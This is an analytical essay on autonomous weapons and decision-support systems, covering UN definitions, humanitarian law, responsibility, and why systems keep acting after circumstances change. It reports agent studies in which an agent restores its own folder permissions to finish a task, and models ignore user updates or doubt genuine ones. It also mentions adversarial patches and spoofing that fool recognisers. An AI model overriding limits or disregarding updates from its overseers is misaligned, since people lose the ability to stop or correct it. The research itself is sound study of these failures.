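# Human judgement and task competence in autonomous military AI: who is responsible when a system acts after circumstances have changed

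## Autonomous military systems and the people around them

An autonomous military system is a machine that carries out a military task without further instructions once a person has activated it. Some haul supplies or monitor borders, but governments argue about the ones that attack targets. Navies have had simple versions of these since about 1980. Software that recognises objects in sensor data may soon allow such systems to attack many more kinds of target, in places where civilians live.

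An autonomous military system can fail by missing its target or hitting the wrong object. It can also do exactly what its commander ordered after the facts behind the order have changed, for example by attacking a building that soldiers have left and a family has moved back into. The system has then shown *task competence*, the reliable performance of a defined task under the conditions the task was defined for. But nobody has exercised *judgement*, which means deciding whether to do the task at all in the current situation. Who should answer for the harm to the family depends on the kind of system, the people involved and their legal duties.

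### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The usual example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed against incoming missiles and aircraft. According to the legal scholar Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the gun searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether the shot worked, all without an operator's input. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Autonomous weapons therefore predate modern AI. Not every drone is an autonomous weapon, since a person may make every decision about targets and force when a drone is remotely operated, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains.

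A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to decide on. Project Maven, a US military programme, applies computer vision to video and satellite imagery, marks the objects it detects and passes the results to human analysts. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates software of this general type back to the 1970s. Early versions ran on decision trees that programmers wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data.

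The legal difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is fairly clear. An autonomous weapon applies force itself, so the law on weapons covers it. With a decision-support system, a human makes at least one decision before any force is used. In practice, the difference can be small. Sari notes that some software leaves the human decision open, while other software narrows it to confirming what is already on the screen.

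### The dispute over definitions

Most governments and campaigners use something close to the definition above. The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) describes autonomous weapons as those that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses very similar wording. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) adds that the selection is based on sensor processing rather than human input.

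This definition, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls the "standard view", is too broad. The paper points out that the definition covers missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals, and even landmines. Read literally, it might also cover a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda.

A narrower definition has its own problems. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. It has since softened that language. In 2022 the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard proposed that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood reply that weapons which rewrite themselves in the field could never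 pass the testing that the law requires, so a definition that requires this ability would make autonomous weapons illegal by definition. Their objection seems right for weapons that keep learning after launch, but less obviously right for Taddeo and Blanchard's minimum requirement, since quite ordinary software changes its internal states.

There is also no agreement on what "select" means. Typically an operator chooses a category, such as enemy vehicles matching certain parameters, and the machine finds a particular vehicle. If "selection" covers both steps, people and machine share it, and it looks fully automatic only when the definition leaves out the operator's part. Sari prefers to ask who does which part of the work rather than argue over the word.

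A UN expert group has worked on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, one of the most debated issues in one week's talks was which functions the definition should list, and the argument centred on "identify". By December, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) included the word alongside "select" and "engage". If a weapon must perform all the listed functions on its own to count, each added function narrows the category.

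According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's definition, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, and can do so with deadly results. They object that debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people, so the word "lethal" excludes very little.

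Before the adoption, the chair put his reading of the definition on record, and an automatic United Nations transcript preserves it. In his reading, whether a system falls within the definition depends on what it can do, whatever its makers built it for. A weapon that picks its own targets from a category is therefore included. He treated a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attackers have themselves identified, as a different case. The US definition of *semi-autonomous* weapons makes much the same distinction. This distinction matters less than one might expect when circumstances change, because a missile sent after a formation that an officer picked out an hour ago can arrive after the formation has surrendered.

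The wording could still change. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate uses a shorthand for the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the *human out of the loop*, nobody can intervene between activation and strike, though a person still chose the weapon, the place and the kind of target.

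The standard definition counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous even though a human supervises it, and excludes only weapons with a human in the loop. These labels don't specify what the supervisor can see or how many seconds she has to act. States disagree about how much supervision to demand. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats the UN text's requirement of human judgement and control as essential. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated that such language does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

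### One attack, step by step

Suppose a NATO force wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar. The table shows the planned version of the process, as Sari describes it, and marks where machines now do some of the work.

| Step | What people do | Where a machine may act |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | NATO's governing council decides which sets of targets are open to attack at all; the commander sets aims and priorities | Machine work starts at the next step |
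| Finding | Analysts search for the radar and locate it | Software such as Maven detects, classifies and tracks objects |
| Development | Analysts work out what the radar does and how much the enemy depends on it | Software matches its signature to known types |
| Validation | Staff check that the intelligence is accurate and current, that the radar is a lawful target and that the force's own rules allow the attack | Software cross-checks separate data sources |
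| Ranking and approval | Staff rank the radar against other targets, match a weapon to it and weigh the expected civilian harm before it goes on the final list | Software reportedly helps to rank targets |
| Positive identification | The crew confirm that the object in front of them is the radar on the list | An autonomous weapon compares sensor data with a stored target profile |
| Attack | The crew fire | An autonomous weapon fires |
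| Assessment | Analysts judge the result | Some weapons, Phalanx among them, check their own hits |

Sari finds that no existing system runs the whole chain. Part of it is hard to automate because judging whether a source is credible is difficult to reduce to a formula, though software can corroborate information. Journalists have reported that Israel's Habsora system, for instance, checks whether a flagged telephone number is at the address on file before raising an alert.

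When a target appears unexpectedly and the chance to attack it may soon pass, the force applies the same tests in a compressed form, often knowing less about the target. In a planned attack, the danger is delay, because people do most of their thinking in the middle rows of the table and an autonomous weapon takes over near the bottom, perhaps hours later. The weapon can check that the object still looks like the radar on the list, but it will not check whether the reasons for listing it still hold unless someone has given it the means.

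### The people

Political authorities decide what kinds of target to allow and which weapons to pay for, and procurement officials turn those decisions into contracts. According to a note from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which UNODA (the UN's disarmament office) lists with its March 2026 meeting, states make some of the most important choices during procurement, when they carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. If no contract requires a way to recall a weapon in flight, the operator probably won't have one.

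Developers build the sensors, the software and the target profile. Testers find out where these stop working, and the ICRC wants states to keep the draft UN requirement for testing in realistic and variable surroundings. Legal advisers review the weapon before it enters service and advise on particular attacks. The commander chooses the task and sets the *operating limits*, which are bounds on time, area, target type and number of attacks, and conditions for stopping. The operator activates the weapon and, if she is on the loop, watches it. She is often the last person who could notice a change in circumstances, but she usually had no say in what her screen shows.

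### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and the ICRC stresses that it applies to every use of AI in war. Three IHL rules come up repeatedly.

*Distinction* means telling fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and attacking only the fighters and military objects. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature, while others are military only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, then goes back to carrying passengers before the strike. Partly for this reason, the ICRC wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. In August 2026 it complained that the UN draft no longer included this restriction.

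*Proportionality* forbids an attack if its planners expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Some civilian harm can be lawful, but the target itself must be lawful before harm is weighed against advantage.

*Precautions* are the practical steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, such as calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The ICRC suggests that the operator must finish verifying before launch. Sari argues that this is impossible when a weapon will search for its own target, because there is no particular object to verify when the operator activates it. On Sari's view, the duty to verify continues until the weapon has found a target. If Sari is right, the weighing of civilian harm can't be complete at launch either. This looks like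 the better reading, but it creates a problem because the duty may fall due when only a machine is present.

### Responsibility, accountability, liability

People use *responsibility*, *accountability* and *liability* interchangeably, which causes much confusion. Responsibility is having done something or allowed it to happen. Accountability is having to answer to somebody for it. Liability is having to pay or be punished for it.

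If a tester certifies a recognition system without trying it in fog, and the system later mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier in fog, she bears some responsibility whether or not anyone finds out. She is accountable only if an inquiry or a superior can make her explain the certificate. Her government may pay compensation while she faces no penalty. None of this can apply to the weapon itself. The UN group's draft text of early 2026 recognised that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, which the campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026).

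### What exists in late 2026

Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and often under supervision, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The paper warns that limits on where states use these weapons, and against which targets, are loosening. A joint statement by Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch cites growing reports of testing and deployment. Those reports are hard to check from outside because, as Anews observes, public information doesn't always establish how far a person was involved in a given attack. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That figure doesn't show how many are caused by autonomous weapons, because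 it includes drones that a pilot steers all the way.

The largest announced plan is the US Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. The official statement, published in Newsroom America's *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), promises a command under a four-star officer by 1 October 2027 to expand autonomous warfare across the armed forces. An interim effort, Project Agincourt, is to prepare for the command. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Hegseth also said the military would test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. In combat testing, the tester and the operator could be the same person. U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced a separate, smaller body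 of the same name in April for its own region.

The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a decision-support project to put AI into battle management and targeting. The Pentagon's 2027 budget proposal would give its autonomous warfare group about $54 billion, up from roughly $226 million, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts.

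A later press report, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), describes a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The memo sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating a commander and gives October 2027 as the date for *initial* operational capability, which is less than a finished command. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. Under the memo, if Congress doesn't legislate, the defense secretary would delegate whatever authorities he already holds.

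## How a system can do its task well and still act wrongly

Suppose that at 06:00 a commander authorises an autonomous aircraft to attack army trucks on a 10 km stretch of road until 10:00. Her staff have checked that the enemy is moving soldiers and ammunition along the road and that civilians are keeping off it. The aircraft flies up and down the road, compares its camera images with a stored profile of an army truck, and attacks whatever matches. For two hours it hits the targets the commander intended.

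At 08:00 the army abandons its remaining trucks and retreats on foot across the fields. People from a nearby village take the trucks and drive down the same road to escape the fighting. The aircraft recognises trucks as well as it did at 06:00, and it is still inside its area and time window. At 08:20 it finds and destroys a truck with a family inside.

It is hard to say whether the aircraft failed. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, uses a Pentagon definition under which a system fails if it cannot perform "as intended or designed". The aircraft performed as designed, and an engineer who checked it against its specification that afternoon would find nothing wrong, but it did something its commander never intended. The paper's chart of causes supports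 calling this a failure, because it includes a change in the context for lethal force after launch and lists this separately from a change in the environment. UNIDIR also counts a failure as an accident if it harms people whom nobody meant to harm.

### What the aircraft calculates

The recogniser in the aircraft is a neural network, a program that learns from large numbers of labelled examples. It takes the sensor data and returns a probability for each label it has learnt, such as truck, car or bus. The aircraft attacks if the probability of "truck" is above a threshold, say 0.95, and the place and time are within the commander's limits.

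The commander's permission depends on more than the label. It also depends on the *assumptions behind the order*, the facts that must stay true for the authorised action to remain lawful and sensible. Here the assumptions include that enemy soldiers are using the trucks, that few civilians are nearby, that the two sides are still fighting, and that losing trucks would hinder the enemy. If an attack is right only when the object is a truck and the assumptions hold, then

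P(right | *x*) = P(truck | *x*) × P(assumptions hold | truck, *x*)

The aircraft calculates only P(truck | *x*). Its software may not represent the assumptions, in which case its firing rule in effect sets their probability to 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that P(truck | *x*) is 0.98 and that at 06:30 a well-informed officer would put the probability that the assumptions hold at 0.95. An attack is then right with a probability of about 0.93. At 08:20 the recogniser still returns 0.98, although the officer, if she had seen the villagers climb in, would now put the probability that the assumptions hold close to zero.

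Better recognition does not help after 08:00, when the trucks are full of villagers. If engineers raise the recognition rate from 0.98 to 0.999, the aircraft misses fewer of those trucks.

The legal principle is fairly well established. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute and the ICRC, holds that an attack's lawfulness depends on the "continuing validity of the user's assumptions" about the target and its surroundings. The facts can change between programming and activation, and again between activation and the strike. The study adds that the same problem affects older weapons that follow fixed rules ("if *x* happens, do *y*"). Such a weapon always does *y*, but the effect of *y* depends on who is there. Engineers therefore won't remove the problem by replacing machine learning with simpler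 software.

The attack is unjustified even if an army truck counts as military by nature whoever drives it. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects of that kind, but as Boulanin and colleagues point out, the law also requires that destroying the object offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Destroying a truck that the army has given up offers little or none. Anyone who knew about the family would also have to count them when weighing civilian harm. The study's examples of safe categories are naval vessels and incoming missiles, which civilians are unlikely to take over.

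### Five kinds of changed context

*Changed context* means a change, after an order is given, in a fact that determined whether the order was right. The table groups these changes by the fact that changed, using variations on the convoy example.

| What changes | Example | Does it show in the sensor data? |
|---|---|---|
| The target's status | Soldiers in a truck surrender, or all of them are wounded | Sometimes: a camera may pick up a white cloth, but not wounded men under a canvas roof |
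| The surroundings | A bus full of civilians pulls up behind an army truck | Usually, if the sensor covers enough of the road and the software looks for people as well as trucks |
| The purpose | The two governments agree a ceasefire at 07:30 | No: the trucks look the same |
| The truth of stored information | The target file lists a depot beside the road that is now a clinic | Often not: from above, the building may look as it always did |
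| The signals, because the enemy alters them | The enemy sets out dummy trucks, or broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals | The data change, but the enemy has chosen them to look normal |

In the original convoy example, both the target's status and its surroundings change, because the trucks have changed hands and civilians have arrived. In Boulanin and colleagues' example of a house that soldiers have moved out of, only the target's status changes. Engineers can write rules for some of these changes. Boulanin and colleagues consider programming a weapon to hold its fire when it detects a white flag, but object that the weapon would still lack a person's ability to adapt the decision to the circumstances. For example, a soldier without a flag might wave a shirt, which the rule might not cover.

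A ceasefire immediately removes the justification for every attack on the road, but it changes nothing there that a camera could detect. Better cameras therefore would not help, and the aircraft can learn of the ceasefire only if somebody sends it a message.

Stale information differs from the other kinds because the change often comes before the order. The depot may have become a clinic last year without anyone updating the file. In that case, the commander's assumption was false from the start, and watching for changes after 06:00 would not reveal the error.

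When an enemy alters the signals a system receives, the system's picture of the world becomes wrong, though the world itself may not have changed. UNIDIR lists jamming (drowning out a signal), spoofing (sending a false one) and decoys among the causes of failure. A carefully computed pattern that looks like meaningless decoration to a person can also mislead recognisers based on neural networks. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) deals with such patterns, which designers compute digitally and then use in the physical world against software that finds vehicles from the air. An enemy can also change the real context on purpose, for example by using civilians as shields, which UNIDIR's chart includes.

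### Distribution shift and how software looks for it

Changed conditions can cause what engineers call *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. Researchers distinguish *covariate shift*, where the right label stays the same but the picture looks different (a truck in snow, for a recogniser trained on summer photographs), from *semantic shift*, where the object belongs to no category the system has learnt (a camel, for a recogniser trained on trucks and cars).

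*Out-of-distribution detection* is the attempt to catch such inputs automatically. It usually works like this:

1. Engineers train a network on labelled images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and turns the features into a score for each label. A formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
2. For each new image, the detector calculates how ordinary the image is. One method takes the highest of the label probabilities, on the theory that an uncertain network is looking at something strange. Another measures how far the image's features lie from those of the training images.
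3. Engineers choose a threshold that lets through most ordinary images, typically 95% of them.
4. In use, the detector flags any image that falls on the wrong side of the threshold, and the system can then hold its fire or call a person.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on a network's uncertainty or its features don't measure whether an image is unlike those the network was trained on. A network trained only on trucks and cars learns whatever features separate the two. If a dog shares the truck-like features, the network will confidently label it a truck and the detector will not flag it. The researchers tested 14 image networks and found that uncertainty-based methods missed, on average, over 60% of the unfamiliar images at the usual 95% threshold. In a small demonstration, they trained a network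 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A feature-based detector scored 0.537 at distinguishing the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Larger networks are better at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but Li and colleagues found that even the largest one they tested, trained on an internet-scale set of images, mixed up some of the two so thoroughly that no detector using its features could separate them. Adding an "anything else" category worked only when the strange objects in training resembled those in the test. Training a network to be unsure about odd inputs made it less accurate at recognising ordinary objects when the picture was degraded.

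### Why the detector stays silent about the convoy

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would probably not stop the aircraft from attacking the family. From above, an army truck on a road looks the same at 08:20 as at 06:20, and the training set contained thousands of similar examples. There may be no distribution shift to detect, even though the context has changed.

Suppose there is a 10% chance, before the system looks, that villagers have taken over a truck. If the image is equally likely whether soldiers or villagers are inside, the chance after looking is still 10%. Looking longer or using a better recogniser does not help, because the image carries no information about who is inside. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) repeats the general result that no detector can be perfect where normal and abnormal situations can produce the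 same inputs. It also constructs a detector for the easier case, in which a clear gap separates the two kinds of input.

Now suppose the camera shows mattresses tied to the roof, and that mattresses are ten times as likely on a refugee's truck as on an army truck. The odds that villagers are inside rise from 1:9 to 10:9, or from a 10% chance to about 53%, which ought to be enough to stop an attack.

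A recogniser may well ignore mattresses on a truck, even though they could suggest that the truck belongs to villagers rather than soldiers. It is trained only to tell trucks from other things, and engineers work hard to make sure that mud and odd loads don't stop it from recognising a truck. Li and colleagues note the general conflict that designers try to keep a network's answer steady when the picture changes in ways that don't affect the label, but then use the same answer to detect that something has changed. Engineering that makes the aircraft better at its task can therefore also remove the few clues to the changed context that its camera does pick up.

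### The frame problem

Even if the aircraft could receive and store new facts, it would still have to work out which of its other beliefs a change affects. Philosophers and computer scientists call this difficulty the *frame problem*.

The problem began as a technical one in 1969, when the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic. It is easy to write a rule that driving a truck changes its position. But it doesn't follow logically from that rule that the truck's colour and the height of the bridges stay the same, so the programmer must write a rule for each of those as well. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, that comes to about 100,000 rules, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged. Logicians later found ways to avoid writing all these rules, usually by assuming that everything stays the same unless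 a rule explicitly changes it.

The default works well if the rules about what changes are complete. In war they aren't, and the default produces the convoy error in its purest form, because the computer treats everything the staff established at 06:00 as true until somebody enters a correction.

Philosophers use the term "frame problem" more broadly, for the problem of how a system can tell which consequences of its actions are relevant. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that must get its spare battery, which is on a wagon, out of a room before a bomb goes off. The robot is designed to work out the side effects of its actions, and the bomb explodes while it is still proving that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The robot doesn't have time to check every consequence, but to check only the relevant ones it must already be able to tell which those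 are.

Suppose the aircraft in the convoy example receives a true report at 08:05 that the enemy brigade has withdrawn on foot. The report doesn't mention civilians. To conclude that the attacks on trucks should stop, a reasoner must infer that the brigade has left its vehicles behind, that people nearby want to flee, that they will take any vehicle they can find, and that the trucks on the road are probably carrying them. The report has no bearing on thousands of other stored facts, such as the aircraft's fuel consumption. A programmer could write a rule for this chain of inferences, but would have to think of the chain first.

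Language models, the networks behind chatbots, have learned a great many everyday connections from text, and a current one would quite likely draw the right conclusion if asked who might be driving the trucks. It is less clear that a system would take this into account unprompted in the middle of a task.

### Experiments with changed conditions

No public experiment reproduces the convoy, with a weapon, a real order and a change of context. Several recent ones test parts of it.

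In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, Fang, Jeon and colleagues trained four standard detectors to find cars in aerial photographs from one set of places, then tested them on photographs of Utah. They measured *average precision*, which rises when a detector finds more cars and falls when it raises false alarms. A perfect score is 100%. A detection counted as correct if it fell within about 1.5 metres of the car's centre. Detectors trained on images from Selwyn in New Zealand scored 53.1% to 63.2% in Utah, and those trained on a public collection of aerial images scored 50.4% to 71.4%.

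The researchers then used an image generator to make 20,000 artificial Utah-like pictures, half of them with cars. For the real Utah images that guided the generator, they needed to know only whether each contained a car, which takes much less work than locating every car. After training on the artificial pictures, the detectors scored between 67.1% and 75.7%. Some of the remaining errors may come from pictures that would be hard in any region. The experiment shows that a shift between regions lowers accuracy a lot and that data can restore a good part of it. But it concerns only recognition, which was not the problem in the convoy case.

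*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that do computer work by typing commands. The team took tasks that a strong model could already solve, used software to find an unstated assumption in a successful solution, for example that a certain folder accepts new files, and then made that assumption false. The instructions and the goal stayed the same, the task remained solvable, and nobody told the agent what had changed. The researchers ran seven models on the resulting 345 pairs of original and altered tasks, five times each.

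When the tasks were altered, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the easiest set, from 63.6% to 37.6% on a harder set, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the hardest. Success on the original tasks poorly predicted success on the altered ones. On the easiest set, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 89.4% to 74.2%. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone who buys such systems based on test scores.

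When the researchers put the change into the instructions, the agents recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average on that set. Judging by the logs, though, an agent could notice a change and still not adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something had changed in almost the same share of runs (80.6% and 80.0%), but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its approach in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 47.1%. A judge built on GPT-5.5 labelled the runs, so the labels may favour that model. The success scores, which come from fixed test scripts, also differ widely on the altered tasks, at 74.5% for GPT-5.5 and 35.5% for Grok-4.20. The weaker agents tended to repeat what had just failed.

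These numbers need careful interpretation in a military setting. In every altered task, the right response was to find another way to finish the job. For example, an agent that found the folder locked and restored its own permission to write there counted as a success. In the convoy case, the goal itself has become wrong, and the right response is to stop. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about how well agents notice and diagnose a change, but none about whether they would give up a goal. An agent could rank first by being very persistent, which would be undesirable in an armed aircraft.

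**A model can receive an update and fail to use it.** A message from the commander to the aircraft may therefore not be enough. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed language models a history in which some value changes repeatedly, then asked for its current value. In one version, the history was a log of 2,048 operations, and the models had to work out the current state of, for instance, a warehouse with 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of space before finishing on another nine. When the researchers showed them the current state directly, both models answered all 40 correctly.

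When a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was given a simpler version of the test, 331 of its 333 wrong answers were old values of the item it was asked about. In a further test, Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the model's internal state. On these errors, the classifier gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%, so the model had taken in the new information but still answered with the old.

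The warehouse result is more relevant to decision-support software that processes hours of reports and must present the latest position of every unit than to stop messages. It should not be read as a failure rate for stop messages, because an order to cease fire is much simpler than 2,048 entangled operations. In the same paper, the results were more reassuring on purchasing and scheduling problems whose constraints changed along the way, where four reasoning models each chose the best action on at least 88 of 96 prompts.

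In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users added to, revised or withdrew their instructions while an agent was working through a long web task. Capable agents built on six different models often continued to act on outdated assumptions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) inserted updates while a model was still reasoning, and found that the models' reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the update was genuine. Its remedy was to add a line, written as if by the model, stating that the user had verified the update.

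That remedy is fine for a programming assistant, but a weapon that rejects real messages will keep attacking after a ceasefire, and one that accepts every message will follow false orders sent by an enemy. Cryptographic codes can show that a message came from headquarters, but they can't prevent an enemy from jamming it.

### Which limits more data or better sensors could remove

Changes of place, season and weather look the easiest to address. Artificial pictures closed part of the gap in the Utah experiment, and an army with photographs of the actual road could presumably do better. Singh and colleagues report something similar for agents. Ordinary training raised a small model's success on altered tasks only from 7.1% to 11.1%, but success reached 27.6% when they replaced half the training tasks with altered ones. That is still low, and the altered training tasks came from the same generator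 as those in the test.

If a better camera can pick out people and mattresses, and engineers train the software to treat them as reasons to hold fire, the aircraft could avoid attacking some versions of the convoy. But someone has to think of each cue beforehand and collect examples of it. An enemy who learns that the aircraft spares trucks with mattresses will also start loading mattresses, so such cues become less useful as they become known.

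A system cannot learn from the road, or from any number of truck photographs, that a ceasefire has begun or that its target file is out of date. It can get this information over a radio link or from a fresh check of the file, but only if somebody has it and sends it in time, and the system is built to change what it does in response. Meeting these conditions depends on organisation as much as on technology.

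Two limits remain however much data engineers gather. First, software cannot distinguish between two situations that produce the same inputs, so it needs a different source of information. Second, nobody can write down every assumption behind an order, because people notice many of them, such as "the villagers won't take the trucks", only when they prove false. Boulanin and colleagues report that experts at a 2019 workshop were split between those who expect technology to overcome such problems eventually and those who think the law requires human judgement whatever the technology can do. The first group has a reasonable case where a sensor can detect evidence of the changed fact or a person can transmit it, but they have yet to show how a weapon would check an assumption that nobody thought to give it.

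## Whether people notice changed circumstances better than machines

A soldier watching the road in place of the aircraft would not need a list of assumptions to notice that something had changed. She might see mattresses on a truck and wonder who was driving it, without having been told to look for them. Many opponents of autonomous weapons have a soldier like this in mind. Their critics answer that real soldiers are often tired and frightened, and see what they expect to see.

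People who argue about this tend to confuse three claims: that people notice changed circumstances more often than machines do, that people can learn to notice them, and that people should make decisions to kill even if they notice less than a machine would. Error counts are evidence about the first claim and training experiments are evidence about the second, but neither can settle the third.

### The case for human judgement

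In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan and writes that "AI computes; it does not judge." He accepts that computing may be enough at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little clutter.

Ramos thinks AI will fail in close combat on the ground, where the same sight can have several meanings. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers deal with such cases by inferring intent and reading social cues. Ramos doesn't expect more data or computing power to give machines that ability.

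"Judgement" can mean different things. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, distinguishes it from prediction. Prediction is using available information to fill in missing information, such as whether an object is a truck. Judgement is deciding what matters and how much, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable when attacking the truck. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to make human judgement more valuable because decisions require both.

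In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes judgement from *reckoning*, his term for what computers do, however sophisticated the calculation. Judgement, Smith argues, requires understanding that one's picture of the world is only a picture, caring whether it is true, and taking responsibility for acting on it.

For Goldfarb and Lindsay, estimating the chance that villagers are in the truck is a prediction, which a machine with the right data might do well. Judgement is needed to realise that the chance is worth estimating. For Smith, judgement also includes continuing to check whether the picture still matches what is on the road. Goldfarb and Lindsay's version is easier to test, because researchers can give a machine the question and the data and count its mistakes. A machine that reliably spared the villagers would also be good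 enough for them, even if it didn't care about them.

### What the 2009 firefight shows

In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the Khowst mountains. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

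The story doesn't show that people notice more than machines. An experienced leader with air support, good radios and men he trusted missed the fact that mattered most. The agreement between the reports probably also made the evidence look stronger than it was. If each of three sources is wrong one time in ten (an invented figure) and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. If they share an expectation, for instance because everyone has heard that the enemy is close, that could rise to nearly one time in ten.

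Software that combined the same three reports could have made the same mistake. Ramos concedes that AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But it could have done this only if the feeds had contained a contradiction, such as a tracking device showing friendly soldiers near the target.

Having a person present did matter after the shots. Ramos understood from a panicked radio call that something had gone badly wrong, without having been programmed to recognise panic in a voice. This is modest evidence that people quickly recognise some errors once they have made them. He also answered for the decision, which is a good reason to put a person in charge, but it doesn't show that a person is less likely to shoot the wrong people.

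### The case against relying on people

In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Heller argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his fear. He first tries to show that the law requires less insight into people's minds than critics suppose. A uniform makes someone a lawful target whatever he is thinking. A soldier surrenders by recognisable acts, such as raising his hands, so one who intends to surrender but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target.

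Heller then considers a harder example from Human Rights Watch. A frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look like toys, or if the mother shouts the word "toy", Heller thinks a machine could cope at least as well as a person. If the guns look real and her words don't help, he concedes that a person would be better at recognising that the children are playing.

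But that concession assumes a soldier in good condition. Heller distinguishes being able to decide well from actually doing so, and asks the reader to imagine a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, is terrified and has recently seen a friend die. There is fighting around him, and the children are fifteen. He may mistake the mother's fear for anger or pull the trigger by reflex.

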